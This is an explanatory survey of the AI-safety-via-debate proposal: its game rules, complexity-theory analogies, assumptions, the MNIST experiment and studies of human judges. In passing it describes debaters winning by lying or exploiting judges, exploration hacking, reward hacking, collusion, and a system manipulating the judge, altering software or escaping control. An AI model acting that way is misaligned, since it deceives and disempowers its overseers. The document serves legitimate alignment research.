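# The unproven assumptions of AI safety via debate: how its proponents have stated them since 2018

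## How debate is meant to work, and the kinds of assumption it needs

AI safety via debate is a proposed training method for alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides which of them wins, and training reinforces the winning behaviour. The judge is a person, or a model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that honesty would be the best way to win, so that training systems to win would make them honest, even on questions that the judge could not have answered alone.

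### Why people may be unable to grade the work

Much of today's AI training relies on people grading a system's answers or comparing two of them. Their judgment becomes a reward, a number that the training procedure adjusts the system to increase. The grader does not have to be able to do the task. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could control its joints by hand, but anyone can see whether it flipped. Grading becomes unreliable on tasks where people can neither produce a good result nor recognise one, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle to spot.

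Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), trace such failures to human limits. People have biases and lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice can take both medicine and law, and some questions call for more specialisms than any one person has. People also have limited capacity, and working out the best transit system for a city would exceed anyone's. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, doing a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report only the most surprising one. An expert who read the finished paper could easily miss this selective reporting.

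People miss faults in much simpler work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people build short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functionality. Of 71 such tasks with a usable result, participants left the defect in place in 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Skill helped, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57 per cent of the defects and the six beginners 17 per cent. Professional reviewers might do better still. The misplaced confidence is more worrying than the missed defects, because a grader who feels sure has no reason to ask for help.

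Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when a system learns to win human approval, its remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind observed a related effect in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the grades. When a weaker model graded a stronger one's mathematics, the stronger model's accuracy peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

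Debate is one approach to what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback on work that people cannot fully check. In debate, a second system as capable as the first looks for flaws in the first system's work and shows them to the judge in pieces small enough to check.

### The rules of the game

In the 2018 version a debate runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
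2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The winner gains reward at the loser's expense.

The last rule makes debate a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Kenton and colleagues, for example, collected eight verdicts on each exchange from an AI judge. If six favoured the debater defending its solution, that debater earned 0.75 and its critic 0.25. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the best way to play is the same. The debaters are deliberately opposed because, if both could earn reward by appearing honest together, they might settle on a consistent but false story.

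Irving and colleagues illustrate the rules with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge, who hadn't considered passports, now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins. The judge's opinion changes twice in this example, which is why the debate continues until a debater has nothing useful left to add, even if the judge feels sure much earlier. Alice also cannot switch her answer to Hawaii, because changing it would concede that Bali beat Alaska.

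All the points and counterpoints that bear on the choice form a huge branching tree, and a debate follows a single path through it, so this one never reached some relevant points, such as Bali's beaches. The path can still be informative, because Alice would have used a stronger objection than the passport if she had one. Her defeat therefore suggests that she would have lost on other paths too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example of another path. The Alaska side objects that Bali is too hot, and the Bali side replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska side then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the Bali side replies that it is January. Alaska loses again. Similarly, an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two professional Go players is stronger by counting the score of one game, without understanding the moves.

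### A method of training

Someone who read only the vacation transcript would have weak grounds for booking Bali, because Alice may have argued badly. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side brought up the relevant criticisms. Debate instead supplies a training signal. Over many debates, the procedure adjusts the system towards whatever wins, so if honest argument wins most often, the system should learn to give honest answers by default.

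Usually one model plays both sides. This is called self-play, and programs have used it to master Go and chess. It keeps the debaters roughly matched, since Alice and Bob share every improvement. Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so developers can also train a separate model to predict them and let it judge most of the debates.

Irving and colleagues note that after training, the debate can stop once the system has stated its answer, although the system could also rehearse a debate internally to strengthen that answer. If a user asks where to go on vacation and the system answers "Bali", no opponent replies and no judge votes, so the user depends on what the system learned in training.

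A correct reward does not ensure that a model pursues the intended objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for the two ways of failing. Reward misspecification means that the reward does not correspond to what the developer intends. Goal misgeneralisation means that the model departs from the intended objective in new situations, even though the reward was right. For instance, a model might collect every reward for honesty in training because it had learned to tell the truth only when an opponent was ready to expose a lie. Debate is chiefly an attempt to prevent reward misspecification.

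### Equilibrium

Proponents use game theory to describe the intended end point of training. A strategy is a plan for every situation that might arise in the game. Two strategies are in equilibrium if neither player can expect a higher reward by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. Suppose that the vacation judge can reliably rank any two destinations, and that each debater only names one. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob names a better one and wins, so her best strategy is to name the best place. An honest equilibrium is one in which both debaters' strategies are honest. Buhl and colleagues point out that in training, the equilibrium applies to the model's whole way of playing across all debates, not to its moves in a particular one.

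Li and colleagues regard dominant strategies as a much more stable and tractable target for training than Stackelberg equilibria. Honesty is a dominant strategy if it is best whatever the opponent does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, so the winning honest reply may differ for each dishonest strategy and may be complicated to work out.

### P, NP and PSPACE

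Much of the theory of debate also borrows from computational complexity, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Three classes of problem recur.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for what is feasible. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find. One example is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula. Finding the values may take an enormous search, but checking them is quick. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, such as deciding who wins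 a board game of limited length under perfect play. The answer depends on whether Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another good move, and so on to the end. Each class contains the one before it, and most theorists believe that each is strictly larger, though no one has proved it.

Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity classes. A judge working alone corresponds to P, and a judge checking one system's solution corresponds to NP. Two opposed debaters with enough rounds correspond to PSPACE, by a theorem that assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

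### Five kinds of assumption

The argument that these rules lead to an honest system relies on five kinds of assumption, any of which can fail while the others hold.

The judge has to be reliable on small claims. Debate can narrow a dispute about vacations to one about passport service, but the judge must still get the passport question right. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training but worry about systematic ones, which a debater can learn to exploit. Winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Even rare errors may matter. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs learning problems in which a faultless judge lets the debaters learn after at most *d* wrong answers, while *k* wrong verdicts force a number of wrong answers that grows in proportion to *d* times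 *k*. In experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reading a debate on an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject raised the accuracy of non-expert human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which still left about two verdicts in five wrong.

Honest play has to win, and a reliable judge is not enough to guarantee this. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the final disputed piece could assess it correctly without noticing the switch. Some true answers may also be hard to defend step by step, such as a researcher's hunch based on long experience. The 2018 paper states this assumption as a central claim that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Even if honest play wins, that may not be enough for safety.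 *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) distinguishes honesty about the claim being assessed from the safety of the whole interaction, because the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a judge interprets it.

The honest debater must be able to carry out the computation its case requires. A debater may know that a very long proof contains a mistake but have no feasible way to find it. With unlimited computing power it could search for the mistake, but Barnes, in the interview with Filan, called unlimited power "a totally unreasonable assumption". Lechner and colleagues doubt that AI systems will surpass people mainly in raw computation. They think it more likely that such systems will have learned facts about the world that people have not, in which case complexity classes capture only part of the gap between debater and judge.

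Debate needs training to lead the debaters to honest play. A winning strategy can exist without any learner finding it, and Lechner and colleagues describe cases where opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters could learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A capable model might also obstruct training through exploration hacking, in which it avoids trying strategies that would earn reward so that training never reinforces them. A developer who saw the reward level off could mistake that for equilibrium.

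A model must continue to behave well once deployed, when questions may differ from those in training and it may no longer face an opponent. Irving and colleagues did not design debate to solve such robustness problems and expected it to need other methods alongside it. Barnes gave Filan the example of a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are, a failure that debate would not prevent. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue debate and retraining during deployment. Errors can still occur between updates, so their plan also requires a low-stakes setting, where a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage.

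One objection is that these assumptions contain the whole alignment problem, so establishing them would leave little for debate to solve. A reader commenting on UK AISI's 2025 research agenda raised a version of this objection about systematic human error, warning that such a notion can grow "to the size of the entire alignment problem".

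## The 2018 proposal: one central claim and ten reasons to worry

Irving and colleagues rested the usefulness of debate on a single claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrated it with a game in which two debaters see a picture of a cat and the judge does not. The debaters may say anything, and each may also show the judge one actual pixel of the picture. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, cannot admit to an eye there, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every lie commits Bob to more claims about the picture, until they disagree about a particular pixel and Alice reveals it. The honest player usually won when people at OpenAI tried the game informally. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper,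 Irving and colleagues said they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, in fairness to the liar, because a detailed lie is hard to construct.

If the central claim is true, the authors thought they could hope for three more things:

- In every equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.
- Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network in small steps, can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it.
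- At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures.

None of these follows logically from the central claim. The authors called the central claim empirical, to be tested in each setting. They said in the announcement that most of their doubts about the rest were also empirical, including whether people judge well enough and whether debate needs too much computation to compete with less safe methods. Whether every equilibrium is honest, as they hoped, is partly a mathematical question, because once the rules and the judge are fully specified, someone can try to prove what optimal play looks like.

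### The PSPACE theorem

To get a claim they could prove, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*, that answers yes or no. The number of statements in a debate then determines which questions the debate can settle.

A judge working alone computes *H*(*q*) from the question *q*, the case of P. In the case of NP, the judge checks a single statement *x* from Alice. If Bob may then reply with some *y*, the answer is yes if

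∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if Alice has a statement that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Each extra statement adds another "for some" or "for every" to the formula. The theorem concerns debates whose number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question. For any problem in PSPACE, it says, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

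The proof takes two lines because it relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this alternating kind. The idea behind that result is itself a debate. Suppose Alice says that a computation will end in "yes", and that *m* bits describe everything about the computer's state at any moment. There are only 2<sup>*m*</sup> such states, so a computation that stops must do so within 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, or it would repeat a state and loop forever. Alice states what the computer's memory will contain halfway through. Bob picks the half he considers wrong, Alice states the midpoint of that half, and they continue until a single step is left, which the judge can check.

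If Alice's opening statement is true, she can give the true midpoint every time, and Bob never has a false half to pick. If it is false, at least one half must be false whatever midpoint she invents. Bob picks a false half each time, and the last step shows that her claim was false. With 300 bits, the computation could run for more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the debate would take about 300 rounds.

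### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Bob then disputes her count for one half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob disputes |
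|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not remove it, because her figures had to add up to seven. If she had said six and divided it correctly, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

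The judge has done four additions and tested one number. For numbers up to 200 bits long, the debate would need 200 halvings, while the fastest direct method cited in the paper would take roughly 2<sup>100</sup> steps.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Bob can find the false half only if he knows the true counts, and an honest Alice needs them too. No real system could compute all these counts for 200-bit numbers. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

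It also needs a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge wrongly believes that 15 is prime, Alice can claim seven primes, place the extra one at 15 in every round, and win. One error among sixteen numbers is enough because Alice chooses where to place the extra prime.

Irving and colleagues admitted both idealisations in their conclusion, where they described the modelled judges as "limited but free of error". The theorem also departs from practice by allowing a different judge for each problem, whereas the people who judge real debates bring whatever abilities and prejudices they have. They called the complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded, more modestly, that a judge's limits need not, in principle, limit what a system can learn to do honestly.

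They then gave ten reasons why debate might fail in practice. Two are mainly about the judge, three about whether honest play wins, two about computation and three about training, though some would fit in more than one group. None is mainly about behaviour after deployment.

### Whether people can judge

"AI safety via debate" lists as its first reason to worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. For example, someone might accept the argument "All mammals breathe air, whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" because whales are mammals, even though the same reasoning would imply that lizards are mammals.

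Alice might open a debate with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's rebuttal may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Since a debate follows a single line of argument, it may never reach the evidence for that premise. The theorem suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited only by the debaters' capacity, but nobody knew whether people were above that threshold.

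Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could take a majority vote among judges, give more weight to the better ones, train them, or avoid the kinds of question that people judge badly. They cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted people's susceptibility to belief bias. Two studies found that time pressure affected the bias, and another found no effect. A majority vote would help with mistakes that differ between judges, but not with a prejudice that most of them share. The debaters would also learn to influence the judge's bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm otherwise.

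The second worry is that people may not understand the debates. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, Alice might claim that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the argument might then narrow to one inference. The debaters agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that the forgetful functor is unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who does not know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. Alice cannot switch to another step, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

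"AI safety via debate" predicts that this example will leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. A debate might also be too long to follow. The paper describes a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory such a judge could be good enough, much as an amateur can check that each move in a Go game is legal and then count the score, but real people might make more mistakes when judging this way. Researchers began testing human judges in the following years.

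For questions that are too hard to judge, Irving and colleagues write, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." They therefore want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, provided it can defend the admission. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game under perfect play, and the debate has room for only 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long to settle. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. The judge has to strike a balance, because debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice a debater that should plead ignorance and doesn't, if its opponent cannot win by pointing this out.

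### Whether honesty wins

Even an unbiased judge might not be sophisticated enough to reward the best answer. Many judgments weigh several lines of evidence, but a debate pursues only one. Alice can summarise all the evidence and let Bob attack any part of the summary, which works perfectly if the parts are added together, as the prime counts are. It is less clear what happens when the parts combine in other ways, or when an argument depends on informal concepts that nobody can reduce to rules. A debater might also need a method of reasoning that people have not yet discovered, and would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound.

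*AI safety via debate* suggests that debaters state their confidence in each piece of weak evidence, so that an opponent can attack only overconfident claims. In an online discussion with Irving and colleagues, a reader pointed out that an honest debater will be somewhat overconfident about half its points and underconfident about the rest, and that its opponent can pick out the worst case. Answers that rest on many weak arguments would then be at a disadvantage. One of the paper's co-authors was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this, but had not settled on one.

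*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formally models the problem of limited time. Each debater reveals one true fact per round, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose it strategically. Suppose the true answer is yes only if ten separate conditions hold, that all ten do hold, and that the judge initially gives each a probability of one half. In five rounds the honest debater can confirm only five conditions while its opponent reveals irrelevant facts, so the judge ends up giving the true answer a probability of 1 in 32. Honesty wins in this model if each debater has time to reveal every relevant fact. If there is even one more relevant fact than a debater has time to reveal, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

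The model does not let debaters make broad claims that they must then defend, though Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to debate. Alice's prime counts were claims of this kind, and they made it possible to settle a question about sixteen numbers in four rounds.

Another of the ten worries is that a debate may not converge. By the last statement, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. If every new statement still swings the verdict, debate is not working. Irving and colleagues point out that researchers can measure this by asking the judge's opinion at different stages. In an example from Kovařík and Carey, the judge must decide whether the number of instances of some rare feature is odd or even, and always expects that no more will turn up. Each time a debater reveals another, the judge moves from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other.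 As a simple check, they suggest reversing the order of speaking. If that changes the debaters' rewards significantly, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

"AI safety via debate" gives as its tenth worry that "training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous". Such training resembles training for deception. The paper replies that systems trained with ordinary rewards can also learn to fool whoever or whatever grades them, and that the authors' attempts to remove the uneasy feeling seemed to make debate worse. Rewarding both debaters for honesty, for instance, would invite them to collude. This reply defends debate against the charge that it is worse than other methods, but whether the most convincing debater is honest still depends on the central claim.

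### What the debaters would have to compute

Playing the debate game may take more capacity than knowing the answer. If so, systems trained by debate would be weaker than others, and developers would have a reason not to use debate. Irving and colleagues are hopeful, partly because other training methods also need auxiliary networks that play no part in the finished system, and because looking for counterarguments is a good way to think in any case. They add that people may not want answers that no one can explain, even from stronger systems. Training by debate would still be slower than training in a simulated world, because it has to wait for human verdicts.

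Simulations that involve chance pose a more technical difficulty. The halving method can check a very long simulation if each step has only one correct result, but many useful simulations, such as those of weather or markets, include random steps. Suppose the question asks for a typical outcome of 1,000 coin tosses, and Alice reports 1,000 heads. Bob can direct the judge to any toss, but heads is a plausible result for one toss. Every step therefore passes inspection, even though the probability of 1,000 heads is 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>.

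Here Bob can easily reply that the share of heads should be close to one half. "AI safety via debate" expresses doubt that such a measure exists in general. Bob could instead show that single samples cannot settle the question by giving another plausible outcome that would lead to a different decision. But a dishonest debater could use the same tactic to discredit a reasonable sample.

Fixing all the random numbers in advance can rescue the theorem, because each step again has one correct result. But the debaters would then have to work out the exact consequences of those numbers. *AI safety via debate* says that practical systems probably could not learn to do this for a chaotic process, where tiny differences grow quickly, and leaves the problem open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later gives protocols that allow for chance. A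 milder problem affects ordinary statistics. To dispute the average of a million records by halving, the debaters need about 20 rounds, and they must describe each subset in terms that the judge understands.

### Whether training gets there

Practical systems do not reach an exact equilibrium, so it matters what debaters do when they are close to one. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would still try to be honest, and would sometimes miss an argument without intending to mislead, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument". Whether training can get close to equilibrium is a separate question, because it might produce nearly optimal debaters that are still slightly dishonest.

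The way the judge awards points could affect whether a losing debater stays honest. A Go player who is behind often starts a large fight, which makes a heavy defeat more likely but offers some chance of winning. Suppose a debater would lose narrowly by arguing honestly but has a bluff that works one time in ten. If a win counts as 1 and any loss as −1, honesty scores −1 and the bluff averages −0.8, so the debater does better by bluffing. If the judge can instead award −0.2 for a narrow loss and −1 for an exposed bluff, honesty scores higher. "AI safety via debate" suggests graded scores of this kind, though they require more information from the judge.

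In the online discussion, Irving agreed with the reader that no one had a satisfying picture of debates near equilibrium. If both debaters give the same true answer at the start, the rest of the debate does not matter. He wanted to know whether debaters might come to prefer agreement for its own sake, even when the answer they agreed on was slightly wrong.

Training might also go in cycles. "AI safety via debate" describes one in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither of them lies, they have no lies to expose and gradually forget how to expose them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. To prevent this, developers can make a system play against older versions of itself, including ones that lied. The first AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against a pool of older versions of itself, but later AlphaGo programs did well without one.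 The authors knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle down at all.

A very capable system might manipulate the judge through text alone, or change the software so that both debaters win every time. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough to take control of a person, so Bob would have time to warn the judge and win. The reader asked how anyone could know that Bob would recognise every such attack and explain it in time. A co-author replied that short statements help but do not fix the problem, and was "not sold on debate" as a defence. Developers might notice early attempts, for example if one side suddenly started winning every debate, but that would not help if the first successful attack also let the system escape control.

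"AI safety via debate" concludes that training "could be unsafe even if the final equilibrium is aligned". A proof about optimal play doesn't cover what a system tries during training, before it reaches optimal play. The ten worries mostly leave out deployment because the paper leaves robustness to other methods.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts, so the authors tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image. The judge, a neural network, saw only a few pixels, and the authors had trained it beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 48.2 per cent with four.

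In the debate version, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels. In the main setup, the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and the judge then chose between the two named digits. The experiment covered all nine possible lies for each image, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. In a harder setup, the liar named nothing and won whenever the judge picked a wrong digit. The table gives the honest player's win rate in per cent.

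| Pixels | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Liar need not commit | Liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4 | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| 6 | Average | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2 | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2 | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| 4 | Average | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |

Honest play had an advantage in every row, but most of it depended on the liar having to commit to an answer. With four pixels, an honest player who moved first against an uncommitted liar did barely better than random pixels. The liar could see which pixels had been revealed and steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit fitted them. This supports the emphasis on making debaters stick to their answers. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues put this down to a quirk of the rules,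 which did not let an honest player rule out an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

The experiment tested the central claim in one small setting and left most of the other assumptions untested. The judge was a fixed network with no preferences about what to believe, so the experiment could not test for belief bias. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and the judge did not have to follow an argument. The debaters were not trained. A search program with full access to the judge chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations, so the experiment could not reveal cycles in training or show whether gradient descent finds honest play. The debaters knew more than the judge but did not have to reason better. The experiment compared debate with random pixels, but a single player choosing pixels without an opponent would have been a stricter test of what the opposition contributed.

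### What the authors asked for next

Irving and colleagues ended with five requests:

1. Theories that allow for judges who make mistakes and debaters with limited computing power.
2. Experiments with people on moral questions about which the judge is biased.
3. Machine-learning games that imitate the relevant properties of human judges without the complications of language.
4. Debates in natural language with real people, as soon as possible.
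5. Research on how debate interacts with other safety methods.

"AI safety via debate" said that work on biased judges could start without waiting for better language models. It suggested, for example, choosing a subject on which people who answer alone tend to be biased, and seeing how the bias changes as a debate grows from one step to two or three.

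## Whether people are good enough judges, 2019–2023

Nine months after the first paper called for debates between real people, Irving and his OpenAI colleague Askell focused on the human judge in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They hypothesised that optimal play in debate results in true, useful answers, and defined optimal play as "giving the argument most convincing to a human". The central claim of 2018, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, can be read as a claim about debaters, but the 2019 definition makes explicit that the outcome depends on what convinces people. If a falsehood convinces the judge more than its rebuttal does, lying is the best strategy, and training will produce skilled liars.

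### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier of whatever the judge brings to it. If a judge is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, an honest debater will point it out, and the verdict will be fairer than the judge's unaided opinion. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know which ones matter also gains, because the honest debater knows which ones to check.

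Some judges accept any statement that reinforces their bias. Debaters who want to win will supply such statements, making the verdicts more biased than the judge was to begin with. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, can have the same effect. A judge with too much of it accepts misleading evidence and ignores the explanation of why it is misleading. Irving and Askell write that an optimal debater facing such a judge "might be quite malicious".

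This picture implies that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. The 2018 paper had already suggested such a threshold, and the 2019 paper warned that debate could do harm below it.

Condorcet's jury theorem describes a threshold of this kind for majority voting. If 101 judges vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, that falls to about 2 per cent.

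Irving and Askell had no theorem showing that debate works once judges pass some threshold of ability, and they called this model "only intuition". The region between clear success and clear failure might be very large. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fail on many of them. If there is a threshold, they did not know which side of it people are on. People can reason about almost anything, but with limited ability and many biases. UK AISI was still worried about systematic human error in its 2025 plans. In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested AI judges and found that debate made one strong model a better judge and a much smaller model a far worse one.

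### Experiments without any AI

Irving and Askell proposed that people play all three parts, two as debaters and one as judge, so that researchers would not have to wait for language models that could hold a debate. Researchers who study how people use computers often use a similar method, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person plays the machine. In Irving and Askell's version, the judge would know that the debaters were people. Such an experiment needs no machine learning, so social scientists could run it.

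Each experiment would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. The results of average debates would not show this. If two debaters were picked at random, the honest one might win only because the liar was a beginner, whereas training would keep improving an AI liar for as long as lying won debates. The experimenters would therefore have to train their debaters, let them practise against each other and keep the ones who win. They might have to start again with new debaters for a different task. Even then, there might be a better lie that nobody had thought of. Human debaters may also dislike lying or have little practice at it, which would make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is.

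Irving and Askell also set conditions for a good test question. The main ones were these:

- The experimenters know the true answer, so that they can tell whether the right side won.
- The false answer is plausible and the judge does not know the true one. Otherwise honesty wins however bad the judge is.
- The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise the experimenters could simply ask the judge.
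- A complete proof is too long for the debate. Otherwise one debater could write it out and ignore the opponent.
- The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
- Nothing except the arguments gives the liar away. Tone of voice might, or the extra time it takes to invent a lie.

They also wanted enough questions and participants for reliable statistics and, where possible, realistic subjects and known biases to test. These aims conflict, because experts who know a subject well enough to debate it may be unpractised at lying about it after careers spent trying to tell the truth, and questions that touch on ethical bias often have no agreed answer. The guessing game with a hidden picture meets most of the conditions, but a judge can expose a human liar by demanding details quickly, and this might not work on an AI.

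*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists seven questions for social scientists. Four concern remedies from the 2018 paper: selecting good judges, training them, keeping to questions that people judge well, and combining the verdicts of several people. The other three are how well people judge without training, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether restrictions on debaters, such as a rule that they keep to calm factual statements, would make judging easier. Whether skill carries over matters most for the eventual use of debate, since developers would rely on judges in subjects where nobody could check the verdicts. Small changes in wording can also affect people's judgments. OpenAI's announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* pointed out that how wrong people judge an action to be can depend on whether the question contains the word "morally".

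Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", on the model of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The project found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results even a year or two later.

### Two trial debates at OpenAI

Irving and Askell had tried a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. One was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. BPP contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. The debaters could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. To avoid revealing which debater was lying, they wrote the transcript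 with hardly any input from the layperson in the room and showed it to several other laypeople.

The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater, who had not needed a brilliant argument to win. The mistake was easy to correct, but the honest debater's expertise did not help because nobody had voiced the misunderstanding and the debater did not know what the judge was thinking.

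In a second debate, the judge could interrupt with questions. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer could tell whether some choice of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm, and after several detours the argument narrowed to one step of that algorithm. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest debater used theirs to show that probabilities in quantum mechanics must add up to one, a rule the liar's step violated. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript identified the liar. Irving and Askell warned against treating the transcript as data, and the judge's questions may have given later readers clues. OpenAI later held a longer series of debates about physics problems.

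### Written arguments, 2022

Larger studies came from New York University. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one right and one wrong option. Fourteen freelance writers read the texts. For each option, a writer wrote an argument of at most 500 characters and chose up to three short excerpts to support it. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge picked their option, and the bonus was five times as large if that option was wrong.

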